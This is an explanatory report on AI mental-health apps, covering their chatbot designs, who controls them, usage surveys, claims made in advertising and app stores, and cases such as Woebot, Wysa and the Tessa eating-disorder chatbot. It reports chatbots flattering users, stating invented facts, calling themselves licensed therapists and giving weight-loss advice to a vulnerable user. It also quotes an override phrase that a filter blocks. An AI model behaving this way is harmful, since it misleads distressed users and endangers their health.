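# Regulating AI Mental-Health Apps: Advertised Claims, Deployed Systems and Accountability

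## What AI mental-health apps are and who stands behind them

An AI mental-health app is a consumer product, sold for emotional support or mental health, whose main feature is conversation with software. Users can type about a bad night, a quarrel or a panic attack at any hour, and the software answers. Some users pay for a subscription themselves, while others have it paid for by an employer, insurer or school. *Your New Therapist*, a 2026 KFF Health News investigation, counted about 45 "AI therapy" apps in Apple's App Store that March, including one with a $690 annual plan.

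Two other kinds of product do some of the same work. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is one that people use for mental-health support although its maker does not sell it for that. A companion chatbot is one that its maker designs for an ongoing social or emotional relationship with the user. The borders leak. On Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, one character called "Licensed CBT Therapist" has reportedly hosted nearly 20 million chats, according to Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*. (CBT is cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured talking treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits.)

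The idea is about sixty years old. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA picked a keyword out of the user's sentence and turned it into a question, so a user who mentioned their mother would be asked to say more about her. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) recount in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* that users found this comforting, to Weizenbaum's surprise, although the program understood nothing.

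### How the chatbots work

Suppose a user types "I can't sleep and I feel useless." What happens next depends on how the company built the chatbot.

A rule-based chatbot follows fixed rules to choose among replies written in advance. The simplest rules respond to a keyword or a button. If a user writes about poor sleep and feeling useless, the word "sleep" matches a branch about sleep and the app shows the first line of that branch. It ignores "useless" if no rule mentions it. Everyone who takes the same path reads the same words, so a clinician can check every sentence before release. But the program easily misses the point, and this user may get a lesson on bedtime routines when feeling useless was the more serious problem.

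Woebot, which many regard as the first "therapy chatbot," went a step further. Its maker started in 2017 and closed the app in 2025. Woebot Health (2024) described a staff of writers, trained in approaches such as CBT, who composed the conversations with clinical colleagues. Classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples to assign text to categories, sorted what the user typed. One flagged concerning language, which the company defined in a 2023 trial as clear intent to harm oneself or others, or recent action. It would probably not flag this message, because feeling useless is neither. Another classifier chose among problem categories and might return "sleep" and "depression." Woebot would then state its guess, ask whether it was right, and open the matching script.

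Woebot Health and most researchers call this design "rules-based" because the software never produces a new sentence. But Woebot also used a learned classifier, which is not a fixed rule. That made it a hybrid chatbot, one that combines scripted steps with machine-learned classification or generated text. Its typical error was to misclassify a message and reply with a well-written but irrelevant script. Wysa, a rival app, once worked in a similar way, and its president conceded in MobiHealthNews' *Q&A* that the software would never catch everything people say, so Wysa's writers drafted each script to do no harm if the software misunderstood the message.

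Other hybrids let a large language model write part of the conversation. Such a model is a system trained on large amounts of text that composes new replies word by word. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, describe a version of Woebot that the company tested in October and November 2023 and never put on sale. In that version the message about sleep would have gone through these steps:

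1. The concerning-language classifier reads it. Had it raised a flag, the app would have offered helplines and kept the message away from the language model.
2. A second classifier checks that the message is on topic. Gibberish, or a command such as "forget your previous instructions," sends the user back to the conversation at hand.
3. The app passes the message to an OpenAI model on Microsoft's servers, together with rules that clinicians helped to write: do not diagnose, do not give medical advice, do not use offensive language.
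4. Microsoft's own filter screens both the request and the reply for hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content.
5. The app checks the reply's format, looks for banned words, and only then shows it.

The generated version might tell a user that lying awake seems to have left them feeling low about themselves, then ask if that is right. The trial randomly assigned 160 adults to this version or the scripted one for two weeks. Users confirmed that the generated version had described their problem correctly in 286 of 292 cases (98 percent), against 178 of 258 (69 percent) for the scripted one. All the authors worked for Woebot Health, so the trial is vendor evidence, meaning data produced, paid for or controlled by the company that sells the product. The comparison is still fairly hard to slant, because users gave the verdicts and staff only counted them. The safety result deserves more caution.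 Company staff read 2,207 generated replies and found no breach of the company's own rules. Yet when one user wrote only that they felt "hungover," the model answered that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories," and no filter stopped the reply because no rule covered it.

A generative chatbot uses a large language model to compose its replies. The app sends the model the user's message, usually the earlier conversation, and a "system prompt" of standing instructions written by the company. Parks, Travers and colleagues (2025), who work for a company that sells such a chatbot, write in *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* that this approach offers more flexibility but makes the chatbot's behavior less predictable. The model may well respond to both halves of the sentence and ask how long this has been going on. It may also reassure the user and move on,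 and the same message may get a different reply tomorrow. Normally nobody reads the reply before the user does.

Language models sometimes state invented facts with confidence, which engineers call hallucination. They also tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them. Tom Insel, a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told KFF Health News that the models are very good at affirming what people feel, whereas psychotherapy mostly makes people address what they have been avoiding. Woebot Health, which was selling a scripted alternative at the time, pointed to publicized cases of models telling users they were bad people.

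In practice, the designs overlap. Wysa now uses what the company calls "Generative AI technology in a deterministic framework" (quoted in Golden and Aboujaoude). Users see the same chat window whichever design an app uses.

### Who controls what

The deployed version of an app is the exact combination of model, instructions, filters and human review in use on a given date. Several parties shape it, and often no single party controls all of it.

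The app company has the most say over the product. It writes the scripts or the system prompt, chooses the model, sets the filters and decides what the advertising claims. If it rents the model, that is the part it knows least about. Executives of smaller apps told KFF Health News that their products run on models from OpenAI or other suppliers, and some founders worried that their apps might inherit those models' safety flaws.

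The supplier trains the model and can change it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to its outside advisers, says that the models underneath these products may not be medical devices themselves and that their makers intend them to change rapidly. The advisers had already called such models opaque and asked app makers to hand over whatever they could learn about the training data. Suppliers also use their contracts to pass responsibility to those who use their models. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, OpenAI's terms forbid using its services for tailored advice that requires a license unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

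Apple and Google decide whether an app is available in their stores, and they display its age rating. It is less clear how much they know about the product. Fifteen of the apps in the KFF Health News count had a rating that allowed users as young as four. Several were labeled in the store as not tracking users or sharing data with advertisers, although their own privacy policies described doing so. When asked about this, Apple sent its rules but did not explain how it enforces them.

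Apps can also disappear from the stores. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested five products with Stanford psychiatrists between January and April 2026 for its report *AI Mental Health Apps*. Two of them, Earkick and Youper, disappeared during the testing. Together they had reported more than 3 million users, who got no notice or public explanation.

Clinicians may write an app's scripts, test the product, monitor conversations, take part in them, or have no role at all. Their involvement in design does not mean that anyone monitors conversations later. Woebot's clinical staff helped write its conversations, but nobody at the company reviewed concerning messages in real time. The same Common Sense Media tests show how much human monitoring can matter. They are independent evidence, meaning that the testers had no financial stake in the products and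 did not need the companies' approval to publish. At Sonar, a service that schools buy, human coaches send every message, and the software only suggests replies and flags concerns. At Alongside, also for schools, a chatbot talks to the student and alerts school staff when it detects risk. When testers simulated crises on these two services, a person phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. The consumer apps had nobody to make that call. Human reviewers still depend on what the software passes on, and Alongside labeled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None."

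Wysa sells to employers, insurers and health services as well as to individuals, and offers organizations human coaching as an extra layer. The British government's Digital Marketplace, a catalog for public-sector buyers, lists it at £1.16 to £3.25 per user per year. An institution can negotiate for human support, while a person downloading the app alone cannot. After buying the app, the institution gets its information largely from the vendor. In a testimonial in Make A Difference Media's directory of workplace suppliers, the engineering company Bosch praises Wysa's analytics for "insight into key health and wellness metrics."

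### How many people use them

The most reliable figures come from surveys that sample the whole population at random. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2 percent, equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationwide, had asked an AI chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Among those users, 42.8 percent did so at least monthly, and 63.3 percent had told no one. More than nine in ten rated the advice at least somewhat helpful, though McBain and colleagues warn that this may reflect the chatbots' flattery more than the quality of the advice.

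KFF (2026), a health-policy research organization, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16 percent had used AI for mental-health information or advice in the past year. The share was 28 percent among adults aged 18 to 29, and 30 percent among uninsured adults compared with 14 percent among insured adults. Only 9 percent of all adults had talked through personal concerns with AI as they might with a companion, which is the use closest to what AI mental-health apps offer.

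Other estimates run from a few percent to well over half. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2026) cites a survey from early 2024 in which 5 percent of US students had sought such support from a chatbot, and another in which 49 percent of US adults with a past or present mental-health condition had. It also cites a review that found figures between 3 and 70 percent, with an overall estimate of roughly 27 percent among AI users rather than the whole population. Diel and colleagues surveyed 812 patients at a German psychotherapy clinic and got 30.1 percent. Much of the spread comes from whom the researchers asked and how they recruited them, since volunteers from an online panel may differ a good deal from a random sample. Figures are also higher when the question covers "ever" rather than "in the past year," and when it counts looking up a symptom rather than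 only confiding in a chatbot.

Use has very probably grown, but some of the reported increase may come from a change in method. McBain and colleagues compare their 19.2 percent with 13.1 percent in their earlier survey, which they date to 2024, but the earlier paper, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, dates the fieldwork to February and March 2025. The earlier survey also drew on an additional panel and asked about "generative AI", while the later one asked about chatbots and gave examples. In a later KFF (2026) poll, published in June, 29 percent of adults used AI for health information of any kind at least monthly, up from about 17 percent two years before.

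None of these surveys shows how many people use apps sold for mental health. McBain and colleagues gave respondents ChatGPT, Gemini, My AI, Character.AI and Meta AI as examples, all general-purpose or companion products, and did not ask which one a person had used. Figures for the mental-health apps come mainly from the companies themselves. Wysa, for example, says it has helped 6 million people, but that total does not measure how many still use the app. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which Golden and Aboujaoude translate into more than a million people a week.

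### The kinds of law that may apply

Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use, which is judged from its maker's claims and conduct. An app meant to treat depression can therefore be a device, but the FDA does not actively regulate wellness products, which are low-risk products sold for general well-being and not for treating a disorder. Advertising law requires companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, a rule known as substantiation. It can also reach AI washing, which means claiming that a product uses AI, or more capable AI, when it does not. Some US states, including Nevada, Illinois and California, have passed laws on whether a company may present a chatbot as a therapist. Users and bereaved families can sue for damages, and KFF Health News counted at least a dozen suits against OpenAI alleging wrongful death or serious harm. Britain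 and Australia have their own device and consumer rules, and the European Union has added an AI Act, which sets strict transparency and human-oversight requirements for high-risk systems, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026).

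## What the apps claim in their advertising and store listings

Many people first encounter an AI mental-health app through its app store listing. In its App Store listing, Earkick advertised an "AI-powered self-care coach" with "clinical-grade tools" that could reduce anxiety "by up to 50%" and did "no tracking." The description ended with a note that Earkick offers no diagnostic measurements or treatment advice.

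Companies make five main kinds of claim: about the technology, its effect on symptoms, the product's clinical or scientific standing, its professional identity (such as "therapist"), and its privacy or safety. Each kind depends on different facts, some of which hardly anyone outside the company can check.

### Five kinds of claim

An app could accurately call itself "AI-powered" with only a single classifier behind a scripted conversation, although users may well take the phrase to mean that the software understands whatever they type. A few years ago, such software often could not do that. Haque and Rubya (2023), in *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps*, studied ten popular apps by reading their store descriptions, using each one for at least three days, and analyzing 6,245 user reviews. Six of the ten let users answer only by choosing from prewritten replies. One of those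 six was Mindspa, which they classed as a "virtual therapist."

The company behind an app knows what software it runs, and an AI supplier knows which companies use its model, but outsiders see much less. *What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 popular Android apps for mental health and life coaching. Fourteen companies disclosed in their privacy policies that an outside AI provider processes users' data, but only five named the provider. Rosebud, a journaling app, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq. The researchers also recorded the apps' network traffic, which shows where a phone sends a message but not whether the company's own server then passes it to OpenAI or runs it through a script.

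Claims about symptoms need context as well as an accurate number. Earkick's "up to 50%" would be literally true if one user's anxiety score had halved. To support what most readers probably take the claim to mean, the company would have to say how it measured anxiety, in how many users, and compared with whom. The comparison matters because people tend to download such an app when they feel bad, and some would feel better a few weeks later without it. Earkick's listing cited no study that readers could check. Independent researchers could run their own trial, but it would cost money and take months.

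Youper's claim was easier to check. In 2024 its App Store listing had the heading "Proven effective by scientists" and named a Stanford University study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Mobile Phone Apps for Child Mental Health*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) noted that the study followed Youper's paying users. They considered the results promising but wanted randomized trials before calling the app effective.

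Apps' claims of scientific support are often about a method more than the product. In the App Store listing for *AI Therapist*, the developer offers "Proven CBT methods." Anyone can check the published research on whether CBT works for anxiety. But a clinician would have to read many of the app's conversations to judge whether it delivers anything a CBT therapist would recognize, and it would take a trial to find out whether those conversations help anyone.

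That app's full name, "AI Therapist - Stress, Anxiety," is also a claim of professional identity. Licensing boards can confirm whether a human therapist is licensed. Software has no license, so the title "Licensed CBT Therapist," which Golden and Aboujaoude describe a Character.AI chatbot using, is plainly false. The word "therapist" alone is harder to judge. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told KFF Health News that "therapy" is not a legally protected term, though some states now forbid companies from calling a chatbot a therapist.

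Earkick's changes of wording show that commercial motives can influence how a company describes its app. The company at first avoided calling its panda chatbot a therapist, according to Fortune (2025), but adopted the word after users put it in their reviews, so that the app would turn up in searches. By October 2025 it had backed away from such terms again, changing "Your empathetic AI counselor" on its website to "chatbot for self care." Fortune reported no accompanying change to the chatbot itself.

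A milder version of the identity claim is that professionals helped make the product, as in Youper's "Created by therapists." That can be true, but readers can't check it without names. *Evaluating Characteristics and Quality of Mental Health Apps Available in App Stores*, a 2025 review of 350 apps offered to Indian users, found that 77 developers (22 percent) clearly stated that mental-health professionals were involved. Another 228 (65 percent) did not mention any.

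Outsiders can check privacy claims more easily than most of the apps' other claims. On Earkick's App Store page, "No tracking" appeared above an Apple privacy label that listed usage data under "Data Used to Track You", which covers tracking across other companies' apps and websites. Developers supply the information for these labels, so both statements came from Earkick.

Georgiou and colleagues also searched each app's code for trackers, ready-made components that report on users to other companies. In 24 of the 25 apps, they found at least one tracker that the privacy policy did not name. Talkie, a companion app, contained 21, none of them named. Because a tracker in the code may never run, the researchers also monitored network traffic while using the 20 apps that did not require an organization's access code. Nineteen of these contacted at least one tracking service that the policy did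 not name. The researchers also typed a distinctive phrase into the chatbots to see where it was sent, but this worked less well because they could decrypt the traffic of only eight apps. They warn against assuming the omissions are deliberate, since developers often include other companies' code without auditing it and reuse standard policy text.

To test a safety claim, someone has to act out a crisis, as the testers for Common Sense Media did. A list of features is weaker evidence, though even the crisis features listed vary widely between apps. Of the ten apps in Haque and Rubya's study, six gave users information about helplines, and two, Ada and Chai, had no crisis support.

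### How often companies offer evidence

The earliest careful count of these claims predates generative chatbots. *Using science to sell apps* (Larsen, Huckvale and colleagues, 2019) examined the written descriptions of 73 top-ranked apps on depression, anxiety, schizophrenia, self-harm and substance use in the Google and Apple stores. It recorded each claim of effectiveness, any support the developer offered, and any disclaimer. Forty-seven apps (64 percent) claimed to detect a condition or to improve symptoms, mood or self-management, and 32 (44 percent) used scientific language. Only two developers described evidence from the app itself. One cited a pilot study, and the other cited data on users who reported feeling better afterward.

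For the 24 apps whose developers had named a specific technique, Larsen and colleagues then searched the literature for each technique together with the condition it was supposed to help. For eight of those apps, they found no evidence for at least one technique. After CBT, the technique that developers named most often for depression and anxiety was "binaural beats," tones of slightly different pitch played into each ear.

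The researchers had also planned to count claims about mood separately from claims about symptoms, but gave up because the descriptions did not distinguish between them. The distinction between feeling low and having depression roughly separates wellness products from medical devices, so vague descriptions benefit a company whether or not anyone intends it.

More recent counts, from different samples, are similar. In the Indian review, 38 of 350 apps (11 percent) mentioned any research on the app, and for 24 of those 38 the research was mostly on usability, acceptability or satisfaction. *The Quality and Characteristics of Digital Mental Health Apps* (2026) covers 436 apps that had gone through a formal quality assessment, for which companies would be expected to provide their best evidence. Of these apps, 118 (27 percent) had no evidence. The most common kind of evidence, present for 68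 percent, was an indication that users accepted the app or felt some benefit. Observational studies existed for 13.5 percent.

By contrast, Yang and colleagues recorded 25 of the 27 apps they reviewed (93 percent) as "clinical-proven." All 27 advertised AI as central to their function and were open to users under 18. The review counted an app as clinical-proven if either the app or the treatment it used had clinical validation, so an app that offered CBT exercises could qualify through trials of CBT that did not involve the app. Only two of the 27, Woebot and Youper, had undergone clinical trials themselves.

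Even under that rule, the count of 25 "clinical-proven" apps does not add up. Yang and colleagues found no psychotherapeutic treatment in seven of the apps, which leaves 20 that could have qualified through a treatment. Woebot and Youper both use CBT, so they are already among the 20. At least five of the 25 therefore had no visible basis for the label. The abstract gives 20 apps, or 74 percent, which fits the rest of the data, but the discussion gives 25 again. The two coders agreed very closely (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but their agreement does not show that the rule measured the right thing.

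The same review's privacy ratings have a similar problem. All 27 apps got a "yes" for confidentiality because each had a privacy policy, but Georgiou and colleagues have shown that having a policy is little evidence of confidentiality. Yang and colleagues also judged that nearly all the apps described their features accurately in their store listings. That may well be right, but an app can have the chatbot and mood tracker its maker advertises and still do nothing for anxiety.

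*Digital mental health apps for young people in Europe* (Madrid Cagigal, Citil Akyol and colleagues, 2026) examines, in part, how companies present their chatbots. In spring 2025 the researchers searched both app stores in Croatia, France, Ireland, Poland, Portugal, Serbia and Türkiye, using English and local-language terms, and kept the first ten results of each search. After removing duplicates and unsuitable products, they coded the remaining 171 apps from their store descriptions. Twenty-eight were mainly AI chatbots, 18 of them available only in English. The chatbots' makers advertised software that could detect emotional states or stress levels, simulate therapeutic conversations, and in some cases feel like talking to a mental-health professional.

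Eleven of the 28 apps had age ratings that allowed children, and another 13 allowed adolescents. Very few of the 171 developers said they had designed their app for young people. Madrid Cagigal and colleagues point out that the ratings reflect the stores' thresholds for content and do not show that a product suits a given age. A content rating makes sense for a game, which an examiner can play through, but fits a generative chatbot poorly because most of the content does not exist until a user types something.

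### "AI therapy" in Apple's store

KFF Health News investigated about 45 apps and asked the people responsible about these practices. OhSofia! AI Therapy Chat, which had more than 100,000 downloads according to its founder, has "therapy" in its name, but its privacy policy states that it "does not provide medical advice, diagnosis, treatment, or crisis intervention." The founder, Anton Ilin, explained the name by saying, "People are looking for therapy." Executives did not think this combination would confuse anyone, because the apps contain disclaimers.

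John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center who studies digital health, disagreed. He said many of the apps "overrepresent themselves," and that people who wrongly believe they have received treatment may put off getting it.

Some of the promises were about results. One company offered "immediate help during panic attacks." Another described its app as "proven effective by researchers" and advertised relief from anxiety and stress 2.3 times faster, without saying faster than what. The comparison could be with no help, a rival app, or a human therapist, and the claim would mean something very different in each case. Despite the precise figure, nobody can test the claim without knowing the comparison and what counts as "relief."

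The age ratings were low here as well. Fifteen apps were rated suitable from age four and another 11 from age 12, so more than half of the apps were open to 12-year-olds.

The reporters also asked several developers why their privacy policies contradicted their store labels. Two said the policies were mistaken and promised to rewrite them to reflect a stance against advertising. OhSofia!'s team said it did no advertising, although its policy included an opt-out for marketing communications. Tim Rubin, the founder of Wellness AI, said he preferred subscriptions to advertising and would change the wording of his policy. He also said an investor had advised him not to swear off advertising, because the data was the most valuable thing about such an app.

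These replies are believable, since small companies do copy legal text. But the founders proposed to correct the policy to match the label, and comparing the two documents cannot establish which was right. That would take a traffic test like the one Georgiou and colleagues ran. The review is also limited because, apart from the age ratings, it mostly gives examples. It shows that companies make such claims in Apple's store, but not how common each one is.

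### "Clinical-grade"

In October 2025, Lyra Health, which provides mental-health care through employers, announced a chatbot that it called "the first clinical-grade AI experience for mental health care." Lyra Health (2025) described a pilot for selected customers, whose members could use the chatbot for "mild and moderate challenges" such as burnout, poor sleep and stress. In *‘Clinical-grade AI’*, an article for The Verge that month, Hart counted 18 uses of "clinical" in the press release but found no explicit definition of "clinical-grade." Lyra did not answer his request for one. George Horvath, a physician and law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told Hart that he had not found the term in any statute, regulation or FDA document, and that every company probably had its own meaning for it.

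In its own account, Lyra partly explained its basis for using the word. It pointed to more than a decade of providing care, clinical input into the design, and a system that flags risk and connects the user with a member of staff. It also cited its "Polaris Principles," standards that Lyra wrote itself and presented as benchmarks for the industry. It mentioned 23 peer-reviewed studies, but these examined the care that Lyra provides, and the company did not say that any had tested the new chatbot. Aguilar (2025), in *Startup wants to train nurses with AI*, a newsletter for the health publication STAT, reported that Lyra had offered no data on the tool's safety or clinical outcomes before the launch. Executives had told him that staff monitor the safety system 24 hours a day.

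Lyra has round-the-clock staff, which most consumer apps lack, and careful design by clinicians may well make a chatbot better. Lyra could have advertised those facts in plain words. The term "clinical-grade" also suggests that the product has met a medical standard, but no such standard exists. Earkick used the same term for an app with mood tracking, breathing exercises and a panda character.

According to Hart, Lyra's executives told STAT that they did not think FDA regulation applied to the chatbot, and that they used medical language to show their care in developing it and to distinguish it from competitors. Horvath thought Lyra was coming very close to the line for FDA regulation. Wright said that companies across the industry similarly want to stand out in a crowded market while avoiding FDA regulation. She added that the agency's process is slow, expensive and not built for this kind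 of technology, which helps explain why a company might use suggestive wording rather than apply to the FDA.

In May 2026 Lyra began to make the chatbot generally available. Lyra Health (2026) now described it as "clinically designed" and "clinically vetted," and no longer as "clinical-grade." The company gave no reason for the change. The newer phrases could at least be true, because a clinician either vetted the product or did not. Lyra also called the pilot successful without giving any results. Both press releases end with the claim that research confirms Lyra's model of care helps people "recover twice as fast." As with the claim of 2.3 times faster relief, there is no stated comparison.

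### Disclaimers as a marketing practice

In 2019 Larsen and colleagues found a disclaimer in 22 of the 73 store descriptions they examined (30 percent). Hart reports that most AI wellness tools now carry one on their sites or in their terms, usually stating that the product is no substitute for professional care and does not diagnose or treat illness.

Some companies avoid medical words in their advertising. Slingshot AI markets its chatbot Ash for "emotional health," and Headspace calls its chatbot Ebb "your mind's new best friend." Others use medical words and then disclaim them. Earkick advertised reduced anxiety under the heading "Proven results," then said at the end that it did not give treatment advice. Stephen Gilbert, who studies medical-device regulation at the Dresden University of Technology, told Hart that it is meaningless to call a product clinical-grade while pretending that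 it is not a clinical tool.

OhSofia!'s disclaimer usefully tells readers that the app is not meant for a crisis, but only those who open the privacy policy see it, while everyone who searches for the app sees its name. A disclaimer's wording can also be too mild to counter the advertising. In KSL's *AI chatbots are here to help with your mental health* (2024), Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School discussed Earkick's statement that it provides no medical care, diagnosis or treatment. He said a company that was really worried about people using its app for mental-health services would write something more direct: "This is just for fun." A company selling support for anxiety is unlikely to use that wording. Regulators and courts decide whether the usual disclaimers change a product's status as a medical device or limit damages.

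### What a store listing cannot show

Researchers who code store descriptions learn only what companies chose to write. Madrid Cagigal and colleagues state that they could not verify whether apps used AI as advertised, or whether the therapists offered through some other apps had the credentials the companies claimed. The method can also understate the evidence for an app, because a company may leave a respectable trial out of a description written to attract users.

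Popularity figures are poor evidence that an app works. Earkick advertised that more than 250,000 users trusted it. Downloads do not show that people kept using an app, and Madrid Cagigal and colleagues cite a study of 93 mental-health apps in which the median app had kept 3.9 percent of its users after 15 days. Star ratings come only from users who choose to leave them. Headspace's average rating in Apple's store was 4.7 in both Serbia and Ireland, but it was based on 216 ratings in Serbia and about 24,100 in Ireland.

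After using Woebot for three days, Haque and Rubya reported that it could not recognize or extract information from what users typed freely. Woebot Health, however, says its classifiers sorted this text. Either the classifiers did less than the company suggested or users could not see their effects, and the researchers could not determine which from using the app.

A store listing also provides little information about changes to the app. In its notes for one version, Earkick mentioned "exciting new updates" but listed only one item, "Bug fixes." A company that runs its language model on a server can replace the model or rewrite its instructions without updating the app on the user's phone or changing the store listing.

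## How the running system comes to differ from the advertised one

An app's description can be misleading when the company publishes it, or it can become inaccurate when someone changes the product. Both have happened with mental-health chatbots. Some companies knew what their software did and had explained it elsewhere on their websites. In at least one case, the organization offering the chatbot says it did not know what software was running.

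### Scripts described as AI

In a July 2021 press release on Business Wire, Woebot Health called its product an "artificial intelligence (AI)-powered health platform" and said Woebot had a "human-level therapeutic bond" with users. In March 2022, the company advertised "sophisticated AI." The app itself combined classifiers with replies written by staff. According to CBS News, the writers revised their questions and answers in weekly video meetings, and programmers then turned the conversations into code.

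Woebot Health openly explained in an article on its website that Woebot was rules-based and resembled a very complex decision tree. The article remarked that Woebot was "widely described" as AI-powered, but did not mention that the company's own press release had used the phrase "AI-powered". In an October 2024 brochure for clinicians, Woebot Health (2024) used both descriptions, calling Woebot "AI-enabled" and "rule-based" as opposed to generative.

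Woebot Health had a reasonable case for calling Woebot "AI-powered." As the company pointed out, the term "AI" dates from 1955, and the field has long included software that interprets human language. Search engines and Netflix recommendations also use AI. If a user wrote that they were worried their coworkers disliked them, Woebot had to identify both anxiety and a relationship problem, which a keyword rule could easily miss. Other classifiers interpreted the user's mood and current activity, or detected when the user had stopped following the conversation. By the field's long-standing definition, this was AI, so the label was not AI washing.

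But readers learn very little about a chatbot from a definition that also covers Netflix recommendations. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many readers probably take "AI-powered" to mean that the software composes its own replies. An advertisement that uses the term can therefore become more misleading over the years even if the company changes neither the wording nor the app.

"Sophisticated" is harder to assess. In *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots*, Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues (2026) audited Woebot using public information from the company. They found a fair amount about how staff wrote the conversations, but too little about the algorithms and no figures on accuracy. Much of the important information was hard to find. A *Scientific American* writer who told Woebot about panicking over a deadline got what seemed like rote replies about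 distorted thinking, but one person's impression can't replace the missing accuracy figures.

A user who knew the app was "rule-based", meaning that every reply came from a script, still could not tell whether an outside company was processing their messages. In August 2023, two of the company's product managers described two uses for large language models: reading what users type and writing replies (Gallagher and Srinivasan, 2023, *AI at Woebot Health*). They said that the public products did not use these models to write replies and that only participants in supervised studies saw generated text, but they did not rule out using the models to read messages in the public app. They also said that wherever the company used these models, it shared user data with an outside supplier.

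Mozilla's *Wysa* (2023) records the company's description of its chatbot as "emotionally intelligent" and its claim that the chatbot "uses AI to react to the emotions you express." In Business Age's *Why we built an AI to tackle the mental health crisis*, the company explained that AI models interpreted each message and the app then took its reply from a library. The AI's part in reacting to users was therefore to help choose a reply that clinicians had already approved.

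Wysa later added language models, and its legal documents record the change better than its advertising does. According to the change log in Wysa's *Privacy & Terms*, the company added "Wysa+ Generative AI" to its list of services on July 20, 2024. It did not add language-model processing of conversations to the privacy policy for a separate app, Wysa Assure, until May 14, 2026. The name "Wysa" has therefore probably referred to different systems at the same time.

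It is still unclear what the language model does in Wysa+. In its terms, Wysa calls the service "neuro-symbolic," meaning that it combines decision trees and clinician-approved responses with restricted use of language models. Wysa's *Privacy & Terms (child-friendly version)* tells children that the AI cannot "free generate" responses. But in a privacy policy on a development copy of its website, Wysa says that Wysa+ uses "third-party Generative AI" along with the company's own AI "to chat with you."

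These statements are compatible only because they are vague. A language model could pick one of the approved replies, reword it, or write a new reply for a filter to check. Only the first option ensures that a clinician has read every sentence a user could see.

The company's privacy assurances are also hard to reconcile with the newer design. In its *FAQs* as of July 2025, Wysa promised that it never shared the details of conversations with anyone outside the company. That could be accurate if it described only the older service, or if Wysa ran the outside supplier's model on its own servers. Otherwise the promise was out of date. By 2026 Wysa was telling institutional buyers that people everywhere were turning to AI and that Wysa was the "safe, evidence-based alternative," although it had called its own approach "AI-first" in *Business Age*.

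### Tessa changed after its trial

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, funded its development and offered it free on its website. Researchers at several universities, including Washington University and Stanford, built it as a closed system with a decision tree of answers about body image, weight and food. They tested that version in a randomized trial with about 700 participants. The company Cass ran the software.

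The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that NEDA began offering Tessa in February 2022 to website visitors who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not already seem to have one. The article also reports that Cass added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, later that year. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, called the change a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature," according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The feature used generative AI, so Tessa could now produce sentences that the researchers had never seen.

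In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorders organization, made the first known complaint. She sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over chips. Cass removed the wording. Rauws said it came from a script, not generative AI, while Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who had helped lead the research team, said her team had not written it. Both could be right if someone else had added to the script. If Fitzsimmons-Craft is correct, Tessa already differed from the tested version that October, whether the reply came from a script or from generative AI.

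Rauws described another incident in early 2023, when the generative feature gave an answer outside NEDA's guidelines. He said NEDA reported it and Cass fixed it. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, told Michigan Public she did not know which incident he meant.

On March 31, 2023, Thompson told volunteers that NEDA would close its telephone helpline and begin to "pivot" toward Tessa. She later said these had been two separate decisions. A NEDA representative had assured Gizmodo that the chatbot "can't go off script." After news of the closure broke in late May, many people visited the site to try Tessa. One was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. Tessa told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, and recommended eating no more than 2,000 calories a day with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000. Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots of the conversation.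 Less than a day later, on May 30, NEDA took Tessa down.

The parties gave these accounts:

- **NEDA** said that Cass had never told it about the change and that it would not have approved it. Thompson said the organization believed the original closed system was still running.
- **Cass** said that its contract with NEDA covered the upgrade. Rauws added that the feature drew only on authoritative sources, that its answers carried disclaimers, and that Tessa had advised consulting a health-care provider about weight loss.
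- **The researchers** said that the version they built could not have given this advice. Fitzsimmons-Craft had to work backward from Maxwell's screenshots. She told Scripps News that she suspected a bug, or that someone had turned on a feature with "ChatGPT-like functionality."

NEDA and Cass agree that Cass added generative AI to a chatbot that researchers had tested without it. They disagree about whether Cass had permission and whether NEDA knew about the change. The contract could show whether Cass was allowed to make it, but a general clause about upgrades would not show that anyone at NEDA understood what this upgrade did.

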